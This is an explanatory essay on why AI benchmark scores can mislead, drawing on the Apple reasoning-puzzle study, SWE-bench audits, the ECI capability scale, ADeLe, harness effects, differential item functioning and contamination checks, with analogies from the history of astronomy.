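Sometimes a fault in the test explains only part of a surprising result. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. The systems did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the systems also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. The researchers saw this as a basic limit on the systems' ability to reason.

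One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the systems were running out of space to write their answers. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several systems wrote one correctly.

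The limit on output has a predictable effect, as the slow clock did. The limit in the Apple experiments was about 64,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each move takes ten tokens, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks fit, at about 41,000 tokens, but the 8,191 moves for 13 disks need about 82,000. Any system will therefore fail from 13 disks upwards, however well it reasons. But accuracy had already fallen to about zero at ten disks, where the answer needs only about 10,000 tokens. The limit alone can't explain that, although some systems may have cut their answers short to save space.

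Writing the program is also easier in one respect, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. A system could reproduce the program from memory without being able to carry out a thousand moves in order.

Lawsen's other objection, that some of the puzzles were impossible, was stronger. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs made up of a client and an agent cross a river in a small boat, and no client may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is present. With three seats in the boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple team had included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. Lawsen later described his reply as a joke that had got out of hand and admitted that it contained mistakes, but it is a mathematical fact that these puzzles have no solution, so this objection does not depend on the rest of the reply.

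It does not account for every failure either. The Apple team reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with only three pairs, a puzzle solvable in 11 moves, yet handled the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, systems succeeded with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they let the systems work in stages, which reduced the problem of long answers, but the systems still struggled at around eight disks.

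The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. A puzzle that large has a solution only if the boat has at least four seats, and then one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time. The three-pair puzzle with a two-seat boat is much shorter but requires more planning. The reruns show that the apparent collapse on large River Crossing puzzles came from the test, but the systems of 2025, at least, still had a real weakness at carrying out long sequences of moves. That weakness looked as sharp as it did partly because the scoring rule gave no credit for a solution with even one wrong move.

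### The problem with checking only failures

Critics of the Apple study began with the puzzles that the systems had failed, and OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that o3 often failed. People naturally look for faults where a result is disappointing. But checking only failures is much better for finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient, because a lenient test marks wrong answers as correct, and reviewers then don't check them.

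Suppose a system solves 400 of 500 problems, but the tests wrongly fail 20 of its correct solutions and wrongly pass 20 incorrect ones. The errors cancel, so its score of 80% is accurate. An evaluator who checks only the 100 failures will find the 20 correct solutions and raise the score to 84%, which is too high even though each correction is valid.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI selected, and the other 362 may have been much better. OpenAI was right to concentrate on failures if it wanted to know why systems were still failing. But it would also have had to check successes to find out how many faults the whole benchmark contains or what score a system deserves, so the 82 flawed problems are best read as a minimum.

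The audit of SWE-bench Pro was less one-sided, since it also checked for tests that were too lenient. But the engineers saw only tasks that the automated filter had already flagged. They formed their own opinions before reading the filter's analysis, which reduced its influence. Even so, their results can't show how often they would have called an ordinary task broken.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, checked the whole benchmark and found that between 15% and 24% of tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figures are higher, at 27.4% and 34.1%, but they include lenient tests, which make a task easier to pass. Without those, OpenAI's figures fall to 23.3% and 24.7%, close to the top of the post's range. Selection therefore probably did not create most of the faults that OpenAI reported. If the true figure is nearer 15%, however, OpenAI's adjusted figures are more than 50% too high.

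Adding a random sample of successes would improve the audit with little extra work, provided that the reviewers do not know which tasks the systems passed. If engineers checked a random 60 of the 362 remaining problems in SWE-bench Verified and found no faults, OpenAI could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 362 were flawed. Reviewers should also read the solutions that passed, since these can reveal faults in a test that looks reasonable on its own.

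Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a ranking without a record of such checks. The record would include the audit's results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on whatever cleaner set of problems is available. An evaluator could compare the two scores to see whether a residual shrinks when the flawed problems are removed. The cleaner set has to exclude problems whose tests are too lenient as well as those whose tests are too strict, or the second score will be biased upwards.

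## The case that the capability scale is wrong

Einstein explained Mercury's orbit by replacing Newton's theory of gravity, without adding a planet or correcting an observation. An evaluator can likewise explain a surprising score by arguing that the formula linking capability to score is mistaken, and that the test is sound and the system has no hidden skill. The evaluator could question the ECI's use of a single number, its S-shaped curve, or its assumption that ten points are the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale.

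### Units of capability

A rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase whether it starts from 5 degrees or from 50. Statisticians call a scale with this property an interval scale. *General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale. If so, a claim that progress has sped up, or that one new system was a bigger advance than another, depends partly on how somebody chose to number the scale.

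The ECI is a good illustration. Take three systems with ECI values of 130, 140 and 150, and give each a new value, A, equal to 2^((C − 130)/10). The systems are now at 1, 2 and 4. Convert each benchmark's difficulty in the same way, call the result B, and the response law becomes

expected score = Aᵏ / (Aᵏ + Bᵏ)

where k is 14.4 times the benchmark's old slope. Every expected score is exactly what it was before, so no benchmark result could show which version is right. But if each year's best system were ten ECI points above the last, progress would be steady on the old scale and exponential on the new one.

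Measuring capability by the length of task that systems complete half the time doesn't avoid the problem. That length is 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 16 hours for Mythos. The halfway point between them is about eight hours if we count in minutes, which is only one doubling short of Mythos, but about one hour if we count in doublings. Although minutes are a real unit of time, equal increases in minutes aren't necessarily equal increases in capability.

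The effect of ten ECI points on the odds of a right answer depends on the benchmark's slope. Ten points multiply the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, so "ten points" has no definite meaning even when measured in odds.

The argument about units can weaken claims about trends, since stretching part of the scale can straighten a bend in a graph of capability over time. But renumbering the scale can't remove a residual on a benchmark, because it leaves every predicted score unchanged. To remove the residual, an evaluator has to change the curve used to predict scores or the number of abilities behind it. The Mercury precedent doesn't support the argument about units either, because angles already form an interval scale and renumbering them couldn't have removed the 43-arcsecond discrepancy.

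### Scoring rules that turn steady progress into a jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used the word "emergent" for abilities that larger language models have and smaller ones lack. It concluded that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric, the rule for turning answers into a score. They reported that the supposed abilities "evaporate with different metrics or with better statistics" (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025).

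Suppose a question takes ten steps, a system has the same chance p of getting each step right, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a right answer is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

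Raising accuracy on each step from 0.50 to 0.70 barely changes the score, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 49 points. A researcher who counted correct steps would see no jump. Better statistics also matter because, at 0.50, a test of 100 questions has only a 9% chance of producing even one right answer, so a rare ability would probably look absent.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) shows that, in general, the more parts an answer has, the more steeply an all-or-nothing score can rise relative to the success rate on each part. If an answer has ten parts and each is independently correct with probability p, the expected score is p¹⁰, which rises 10p⁹ times as fast as p. That is 0.02 times as fast when p is 0.50 and 3.9 times as fast when p is 0.90.

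All-or-nothing scoring seems a good reason to replace the ECI's curve, but the improvement would be small. If an answer takes ten steps and success on each step follows an S-curve, success on the whole answer follows that curve raised to the tenth power, which is lopsided. The fitting procedure can reproduce most of this effect by giving the benchmark a higher difficulty and a steeper slope. If the lopsided curve and the ECI's curve have the same height and steepness at the 50% mark, they differ by at most about six points. The ECI's typical error in the 2025 fit was about ten points. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore explain a sudden rise in raw scores much better than it can explain a 15-point residual.

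All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate. A program with nine correct steps out of ten may not run at all, and its users need to know that.

### Jumps that remain after a change of metric

Later researchers found jumps that the choice of metric could not explain. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that abilities on certain tasks emerged once pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text during its initial training, fell below a threshold. This happened whether or not the metric was continuous.

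*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked word length, vocabulary and other measures of language in small models during training. Several of these measures changed abruptly at the same time, and none has a pass mark that could have created the change. But these were changes in language use during a small model's training, which are different from new problem-solving abilities and from gaps between models of different sizes.

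The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. They do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works. The 2023 argument is now more useful as a check than as a general explanation. An evaluator who sees a jump can rescore the same answers with partial credit to find out whether the jump remains.

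### One ability, or many that improve together

Changing the curve keeps the assumption that a system has one general capability. In its article on "Claudiness", Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves performance on everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want systems that can do many things, so developers work on many abilities at once.

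AlphaGo was better than any human at the board game Go and could do nothing else, as one would expect in the contingent world. Early large language models fit the deep world better, because training them only to predict the next word made them good at many language tasks that had needed specialised systems.

In the contingent world, a general capability score mostly measures how much work developers have done across all kinds of task. It would predict scores well on the kinds of task they had worked on, but badly on a task that everyone had neglected. A large residual would then reflect developers' priorities. Epoch AI considers Claudiness "a bit of evidence" for this world, since it seems to reflect Anthropic's choice to focus on particular skills.

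Correlations between benchmarks don't settle whether one underlying ability explains the scores. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same subject category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The small gap suggests one underlying ability, but correlations between subjects would also be high if the abilities were separate and every developer improved mathematics, coding and science in each new release.

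### Abilities that strengthen one another

Abilities can also correlate because each helps the others grow. A child who reads well learns more words, for example, and knowing more words makes reading easier. The psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a model of this kind for human intelligence in 2006, and Krakauer lists it among the ways a general factor can arise without a general mental capacity.

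In a simplified version with two abilities, each ends up at its own starting capacity plus a fraction m of the other:

ability 1 = capacity 1 + (m × ability 2)

ability 2 = capacity 2 + (m × ability 1)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

ability 1 = (capacity 1 + m × capacity 2) / (1 − m²)

Each ability therefore depends on both capacities. If the two capacities are uncorrelated and vary equally across people, the correlation between the abilities is 2m/(1 + m²). When m is 0.3, the correlation is 0.55.

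Much weaker links are enough when there are more abilities. Suppose there are ten, and each gains 8% of the level of each of the other nine. Every pair then correlates at 0.58, and the first principal component explains 62% of the variance, more than the roughly 50% that Epoch AI found in real benchmark scores. An analyst would report a strong general factor, although the model contains no general ability. The model also differs from Thomson's, in which tests correlate because they draw on some of the same elements.

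By the same arithmetic, an ordinary improvement could produce a residual. If a developer added 10 points to one of the ten capacities, the corresponding ability would rise by 11.9 points and each of the others by 2.6. An evaluator who expected all ten abilities to rise together would find an unexpectedly high score on one test and might look for a special cause. The actual cause would be that the links between abilities were too weak to spread the gain evenly.

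### ADeLe's fixed scales

ADeLe, short for AI Evaluation with Demand Levels, replaces the single number with 18 scales. They cover abilities such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of different sciences, and one rates how unusual a task is. Zhou and colleagues published ADeLe in Nature on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

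Microsoft's *ADeLe* rates each task from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, according to how much of each ability the task demands. A simple sum gets a low rating for quantitative reasoning, and an Olympiad proof gets a high one. The researchers run an AI system on many rated tasks and find, for each ability, the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. These levels make up the system's ability profile. To predict and explain performance on a new task, they compare the profile with the task's demands. For example, a system at level 4 in logic and level 2 in medicine will probably fail a question that demands level 3 in logic and level 4 in medicine, because its level in medicine is too low.

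The ECI counts a benchmark as difficult if systems do badly on it. ADeLe instead rates a task's difficulty from a description of what the task requires, so adding new systems doesn't change the scale. The ADeLe Team criticises the ECI because its scale depends on a collection of systems and benchmarks that changes every few months. But a fixed scale doesn't solve the problem of units unless the step from level 2 to level 3 is the same amount of ability as the step from level 3 to level 4.

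Rating a test's demands can remove some apparent contradictions. Microsoft reports that the same system can score above 90% on one test of reasoning and below 15% on another because the second demands much more. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are supposed to measure with those they actually measure. The overlap was highest for the science benchmark SciBench, at 40%, and zero for nine others. One of those nine is called "Reasoning", which suggests that the team's criterion is strict.

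### Why factor studies disagree

The ADeLe Team defined abilities in advance because earlier analyses differ on whether there are one, two or three factors. The team attributes these differences to changing populations of AI systems and narrow sets of tests. Psychologists can compare results across decades because people's abilities have a stable structure, but developers constantly replace AI systems. If nearly all the systems in a new generation have an ability, or nearly all lack it, the ability does not show up as a factor.

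This can happen without an ability becoming universal. Suppose two tests each load 0.8 on some ability, so they correlate at 0.64. If the ability's standard deviation is half as large in the next generation of systems and nothing else changes, the correlation falls to 0.31. The tests still measure the same things, but the factor behind them looks much weaker.

Krakauer found a change in this direction on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight systems from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four systems from September 2024 onwards. He links the fall to the arrival of specialised reasoning systems, but acknowledges that four systems are too few to confirm it. With only four systems, the first component must also account for at least a third of the variance, whatever the scores are.

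The ADeLe Team also argues that it is inconsistent to give AI systems only one to three abilities while calling their performance jagged, meaning very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. This argument is less convincing because a factor model has a separate residual for every test, so a system can perform unevenly even if all the tests share only one factor.

### Is a richer scale just easier to fit?

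ADeLe needs 270 numbers to describe the abilities of 15 systems, whereas the ECI would need 15. Extra numbers make it easier to match existing scores, so statisticians penalise models for using them. A good fit to existing scores would therefore be weak evidence for ADeLe.

Predictions on unseen tasks are better evidence. The ADeLe Team scores them by AUROC, which is the probability that a method gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the system got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfectly separating successes from failures gives 1.

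| System | New questions from familiar tasks | Questions from unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.870 | 0.843 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.853 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.781 | 0.732 |
| Average of all 15 systems | 0.825 | 0.797 |

If ADeLe had only captured quirks of the familiar tasks, its AUROC on unseen tasks should have fallen towards 0.5, which is chance. It fell by about 0.03 on average. Microsoft describes the method as about 88% accurate for systems like GPT-4o, but that figure is probably the AUROC of 0.882, not the share of forecasts that were correct. It also comes from familiar tasks, and is lower for unseen ones.

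One limit of the result is that an unseen task may still resemble familiar ones. The amount of data also varies greatly between scales, with about 290 questions used for one of the 18 sets of curves and about 7,000 for another. The first version of ADeLe dates from March 2025, and the team has called for new versions to keep up with more powerful systems.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving every predicted chance of success would leave the AUROC unchanged, but it would also halve the predicted benchmark scores. These figures therefore can't show whether ADeLe would have predicted a surprising benchmark score more accurately than the ECI did.

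Even accurate predictions wouldn't establish that these 18 abilities are the right ones. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of abilities matters little, as long as researchers then build predictive models and select the dimensions that matter for each system and set of tasks. This flexibility is useful for forecasting, but it makes ADeLe a looser theory than general relativity, in which Einstein had no constant to adjust. ADeLe's success on unseen tasks supports rating what questions demand, but it is much weaker evidence about how many abilities an AI system really has.

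## Whether the scores alone can tell these explanations apart

An evaluator can blame an unexpected score on an unmeasured cause, a faulty test or a mistaken capability scale, and more than one of these may fit the scores equally well. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the same difficulty in physics in the early 1900s. In *Physical Theory and Experiment* (Duhem, 1954, English translation), he argues that physicists can never test a hypothesis on its own, because they need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. If the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is wrong, but not which.

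One of Duhem's examples is Newton's theory that light consists of particles. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Many people thought this proved that light does not consist of particles, but the prediction also depended on Newton's assumptions about how water attracts and repels the particles. A physicist could have changed those assumptions and kept the particles.

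*The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* (Gillies, 1995) applies the argument to Uranus and Mercury, where the failed predictions combined Newton's laws with other assumptions, including a list of the known planets. The list was incomplete in the case of Uranus, and the law of gravity was wrong in the case of Mercury. A prediction from the ECI also depends on many assumptions: that one ability is enough, that the S-curve is right, that the estimates of capability and difficulty are accurate, and that the grading and software worked.

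Duhem thought that scientists choose between such explanations by "good sense", which he did not reduce to rules. His own good sense did not help him with Mercury. Gillies notes that Duhem rejected Einstein's theory of relativity in a patriotic booklet of 1915, although his philosophy allowed for Newton's law to be replaced.

Duhem also thought physicists were like a doctor, who has to work from a patient's symptoms, and not like a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each piece. An evaluator who has only a table of scores is in the doctor's position, but one who can rerun the tests can often change one part at a time.

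### Two explanations of the same twelve scores

A small example shows how completely two explanations can match. It gives scores in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer, so 50% is 0 logits, 62% is about 0.5 and 73% is about 1.

Suppose developers A and B each have a weaker system with a general ability of 0 and a stronger one with a general ability of 1. All four systems take tests of coding, mathematics and vision, each with a difficulty of 0. If the expected score in logits is ability minus difficulty, the weaker systems should get 50% on every test and the stronger ones 73%. Instead they get these scores:

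| System | Coding | Mathematics | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weaker | 0.5 (62%) | 0 (50%) | −0.5 (38%) |
| A, stronger | 1.5 (82%) | 1 (73%) | 0.5 (62%) |
| B, weaker | −0.5 (38%) | 0 (50%) | 0.5 (62%) |
| B, stronger | 0.5 (62%) | 1 (73%) | 1.5 (82%) |

Both of A's systems have residuals of +0.5, 0 and −0.5, and both of B's have −0.5, 0 and +0.5. The residuals add up to zero for every system and every test, so adjusting the general abilities or the difficulties won't remove these residuals.

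One explanation is that the systems have a second ability, with a loading of 0.5 on coding, 0 on mathematics and −0.5 on vision:

score in logits = general ability + (loading × second ability)

If A's systems have a second ability of +1 and B's have −1, the formula gives all twelve scores exactly. For example, it gives A's weaker system a coding score of 0 + (0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

The other explanation is that there is only one ability and the tests are unfair. Perhaps the coding test runs in software that suits A's systems, and the vision test uses an image format that suits B's. The coding test then has a difficulty of −0.5 for A's systems and +0.5 for B's, and the vision test has the reverse. For A's weaker system on coding, ability minus difficulty is 0 − (−0.5), which is again 0.5. This explanation also gives all twelve scores exactly.

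More questions of the same kind would make the twelve scores more precise but wouldn't favour either explanation. Simplicity wouldn't favour either one, because each needs one extra number per test. As with Claudiness, changing the shape of the S-curve wouldn't help, because A's weaker system beats B's on coding but loses to it on vision.

The match is exact because both of A's systems have the same second ability. If the stronger one had a second ability of 2, its residuals would be +1, 0 and −1. A test equally unfair to all of A's systems couldn't produce that pattern, so the evaluator would have to suppose that the software suited the stronger system twice as well. Testing several systems from each developer is therefore useful even before anyone changes the tests.

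### Running the same tasks with different tools

A more direct check is to repeat the coding tasks in a neutral format with neutral tools. The residual for A's systems should stay near +0.5 if they have a second ability and shrink towards zero if the software was responsible. A result in between would mean both contributed. Changing the tools would not remove the effect of leaked answers, so the evaluator would also need fresh questions.

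The main thing to vary in agentic tests is the harness, the software that gives an AI system its tools and manages its work. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten systems in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks. Because their results covered every combination, they could distinguish a harness that works poorly for every system from one that works poorly only for a particular system.

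The Qwen3.8-27B system averaged 52.8 points across the seven harnesses, 12.2 below the overall average of 65.0. The Goose harness averaged 62.5 across the ten systems, 2.5 below the overall average. If these effects added up, Qwen would have scored 50.3 with Goose. It scored 25.9, a residual of −24.4. With the OpenCode harness it scored 65.1, so an evaluator who had used only Goose would have badly underestimated it.

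Qwen was an extreme case; for the other nine systems, the gap between the best and worst harness ranged from 5.0 to 9.5 points. In the worked example, a residual of 0.5 logits moves a score from 50% to 62%, so differences between harnesses could account for a good part of a residual that size.

Other comparisons have found smaller effects. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 long research and engineering tasks. Each system worked in Anthropic's Claude Code, in its own developer's harness and in OpenCode, a third-party harness. The three systems ranked in the same order every time, and no system's best-of-three score changed by more than 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. The harness would therefore probably not explain an unexpected lead by one of these systems over the others.

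It is hard to know whether a harness is neutral. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared developers' harnesses with two general ones, ReAct and Triframe. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex than in Triframe. But in preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 seemed to do better in Triframe. Using either general harness for both systems might therefore have favoured one developer. It is safer to run every system in several harnesses. *SciWorkBench* (2026) also found that the effect of a harness depends on the system, and concludes that a score means little unless the harness is named.

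People can disagree about what even a clear result means. Yao and colleagues traced some of Qwen's failures to its choice of tools. An evaluator interested in programming skill would call Goose a bad testing environment, while a company that uses Goose would say that Qwen lacks an ability the company needs.

### When bias is a second ability

Psychologists have studied this ambiguity for decades in tests for people. They say that a question has differential item functioning, or DIF, if people from different groups who have the same ability have different chances of answering it correctly. *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective* (Ackerman and Ma, 2024) develops an explanation that Terry Ackerman and others proposed around 1992. In this explanation, DIF occurs only when a question requires a second skill that the test was not meant to measure and the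 groups differ in that skill.

Ackerman and Ma use the example of a mathematics test with story problems written for fourth-graders. Some fourth-graders read poorly and will get problems wrong even if they can do the mathematics. Among fifth-graders who can all read the problems, the same test mostly measures mathematics. When Ackerman and Ma give both groups identical questions and vary only the groups' abilities, the questions still appear biased. The two explanations in the worked example can therefore describe the same fact.

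Whether measuring reading is a flaw in a test depends on the test's purpose. It is a flaw if a school wants to know who can do arithmetic, but possibly not if the school wants to know who is ready for a science course taught from a textbook. Ackerman's method requires the test designer to make this decision explicitly. It represents each question as an arrow whose direction shows the mix of skills the question measures, and the designer chooses which range of directions counts as valid. On most standardised tests, a range of 30 to 45 degrees covers nearly all the questions.

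In the worked example, suppose all three tests have a loading of 1 on general ability. If the two abilities are at right angles, the coding and vision arrows are each about 27 degrees from the mathematics arrow, on opposite sides. A 45-degree range can include mathematics and either coding or vision, but not all three. Nothing in the scores justifies choosing coding over vision, or the reverse, so the evaluator has to choose based on what they want to measure.

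### Deciding which test is fair

So far the worked example has assumed that A's and B's systems have equal general ability. The scores don't require this either. A's systems are 1 logit ahead of B's on coding, level on mathematics and 1 logit behind on vision. Each row below accounts for those gaps by assuming that a different test is fair. The last three columns show how far each test favours A, in logits.

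| Test assumed to be fair | A's lead in general ability | Coding | Mathematics | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Mathematics | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Vision | −1 | +2 | +1 | 0 |

If the coding test is fair, A has the better systems and the other two tests are biased against them, but if the vision test is fair, B has the better systems. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem as confusing biased questions with real differences between groups. Many methods avoid it by starting with anchor items, questions the analyst already knows to be fair, but someone has to establish their fairness by other means.

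In every row, the coding test is 2 logits more favourable to A than the vision test is. Bechger and Maris's *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* relies on this kind of constant difference. It compares the relative difficulty of pairs of questions, because the scores can determine relative difficulty but not the difficulty of a single question. An evaluator can therefore say with confidence that the coding and vision tests differ in how much they favour A, without knowing which test is biased.

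### The same ambiguity in real benchmarks

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found a real example in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that a safe system should refuse. They compared 21 systems from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. When they matched the systems on overall tendency to refuse, the two developers' systems still differed on 13 of 398 requests.

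The requests come in three types: direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each type and matched the systems on those abilities, only one request still showed a difference. This analysis attributed the apparent bias in twelve requests to differences in ability. But the researchers point out that they estimated the abilities from the same requests, so they could have counted a real bias towards one developer as a difference in ability. The exact counts are also uncertain because the groups of systems were small.

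The copyright requests partly test memory, because a system can reproduce a protected text only if it has memorised it. That is a flaw if the requests are meant to measure willingness to refuse, but a publisher worried about copying would want to know what the system has memorised.

Some differences between families of systems remain even after researchers allow for many abilities. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, examined five benchmarks and five families, including Llama and Qwen. Their formula is close to the one in the worked example:

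score in logits = contribution of abilities + easiness of the question + family effect on that question

They allowed for between 8 and 128 dimensions of ability, depending on the benchmark, and still found family effects. To check that these weren't chance, they divided the systems into two halves so that no publisher had systems in both. The effects in the two halves had typical correlations of between 0.31 and 0.59 across the benchmarks, so the patterns are real. Their cause is unknown. Two AI annotators that weren't told which questions had large effects found no consistent difference in content, and the researchers acknowledge that the formula may still be missing some relevant abilities.

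The uncertainty affects rankings. Zheng and Yang rescored each benchmark using only the half of the questions with the smallest family effects. On four benchmarks, this reversed the order of 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other. Comparable random halves typically reversed only 11% to 25%. Removing the questions with the largest family effects makes the comparison fairer if those questions are biased, but hides a real skill if they measure one.

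### The ECI with four abilities

Evaluators also work with incomplete tables, so more than one solution can fit the scores even after they have decided how many abilities to include. In September 2026 researchers published a version of the ECI with four abilities instead of one, because they wanted to put people on the same scale as AI systems. Most people do very well on visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI systems do the opposite, so a single number can't rank them correctly on both.

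The researchers used a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single best estimate. They named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

- fluid intelligence, for abstract puzzles
- scientific knowledge and reasoning
- agentic capabilities, for long tasks
- legacy question answering, for older benchmarks that most systems had nearly mastered

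The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a single ability did, by about 30 times the standard error of the difference, which is strong evidence that one ability is not enough to explain the scores. But the table was only 6% full, with about six scores for the average system or group of people, and many combinations of abilities and loadings fitted those scores. Repeated runs of the calculation without further assumptions settled on two different sets of abilities.

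The researchers then assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled non-specialists at everything, and that a committee is at least as good as one of its members. The runs still disagreed until the researchers also assumed that each new release in a family of AI systems tends to improve on the last. All the runs then found the same four abilities. These assumptions are reasonable, but they came from the researchers' general knowledge, not from the scores.

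Even then, four of the ten final runs fitted the scores equally well but placed the groups of people differently, mainly on agentic capabilities, which changed the forecasts. In the other six runs, leading AI systems were reaching the level of skilled non-specialists on agentic tasks in about summer 2026 and would pass a committee of experts by mid-2027. In the four, the leading systems would soon pass every group of people. The runs also differed on whether these systems had passed the average person in fluid intelligence.

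More calculation with the existing scores can't resolve this disagreement, but collecting the right missing scores could. For example, people appeared to lead on legacy question answering, but this was an assumption, because nobody had run the benchmarks that best define that ability on any leading system. Running them would test whether people do lead.

### Patterns that narrow the choice

Le Verrier used the residuals of Uranus to find the right direction for Neptune, even though the orbit he calculated for it was wrong. We can likewise use test scores to answer some questions but not others, and the most useful clue is which systems and tests share a residual.

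If every system does badly on one question, the first thing to check is the question itself. The fitting procedure will usually treat it as very hard, so the evaluator needs an independent estimate of its difficulty, perhaps from people who have tried it or from similar questions. A wrong answer key is easier to spot if strong systems get the question wrong more often than weak ones.

A system that does worse than expected on every test probably has a lower general ability than the evaluator assumed, or something went wrong in all of its runs. The sizes of the residuals can help separate these possibilities, as they did with the slow clock, which shifted each body in proportion to its speed. Given the benchmarks' slopes, a system whose ECI is 5 points lower than expected should lose 0.4 logits on WeirdML and 1.05 on ARC-AGI. An output limit would instead lower scores most on the tests with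 the longest answers. To see either pattern, the evaluator has to compare the scores with an earlier forecast, because refitting the ECI would lower the system's estimated capability and remove most of the residuals.

When one developer's systems do unusually well on one kind of test, as in the worked example, the explanation could be a second ability, a favourable harness or leaked answers. If A's systems do well on four coding tests that different teams built and ran with different software, a real skill in coding becomes much more likely. If they do well on only one of the four, the evaluator should inspect that test before adding an ability to the model.

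## Whether the supposed cause can be observed separately

An evaluator who can't choose between explanations from the scores alone can look for separate evidence of the supposed cause. Anyone with a good telescope could see Neptune, even if they knew nothing about the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Vulcan's supporters had only mistaken sightings and the motion of Mercury, which was what they wanted Vulcan to explain.

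The supposed cause also has to be large enough to produce the effect. Pluto was near the expected place for Planet X but was far too light. Neptune's mass, which astronomers measured from the orbit of its moon Triton, was enough to account for Uranus's residuals. Likewise, an evaluator who blames contamination for a high score has to show that the questions leaked and that the leak raised the score enough to explain the result.

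### How to look for contamination

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test questions, but few developers publish that data. Evaluators can instead write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A system that has learned the skill should do about as well on these, while one that remembers the old answers should do worse.

GSM1k, from 2024, is a well-known early example. It contains more than a thousand school arithmetic problems written to match those in the benchmark GSM8K. Some systems scored several points lower on the new problems, but the leading ones did about equally well on both sets.

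New questions may be slightly harder than the old ones, which would lower scores in the same way as contamination. Evaluators can correct for this by also testing a second system that has seen neither set. Suppose the suspect system scores 80% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones, while the second system scores 62% and 58%. Evaluators would then attribute four points of the suspect system's ten-point drop to harder questions and six to contamination. With 1,000 questions in each set, the standard error of that six-point estimate is about three points, so even a fairly large test would give only moderate evidence.

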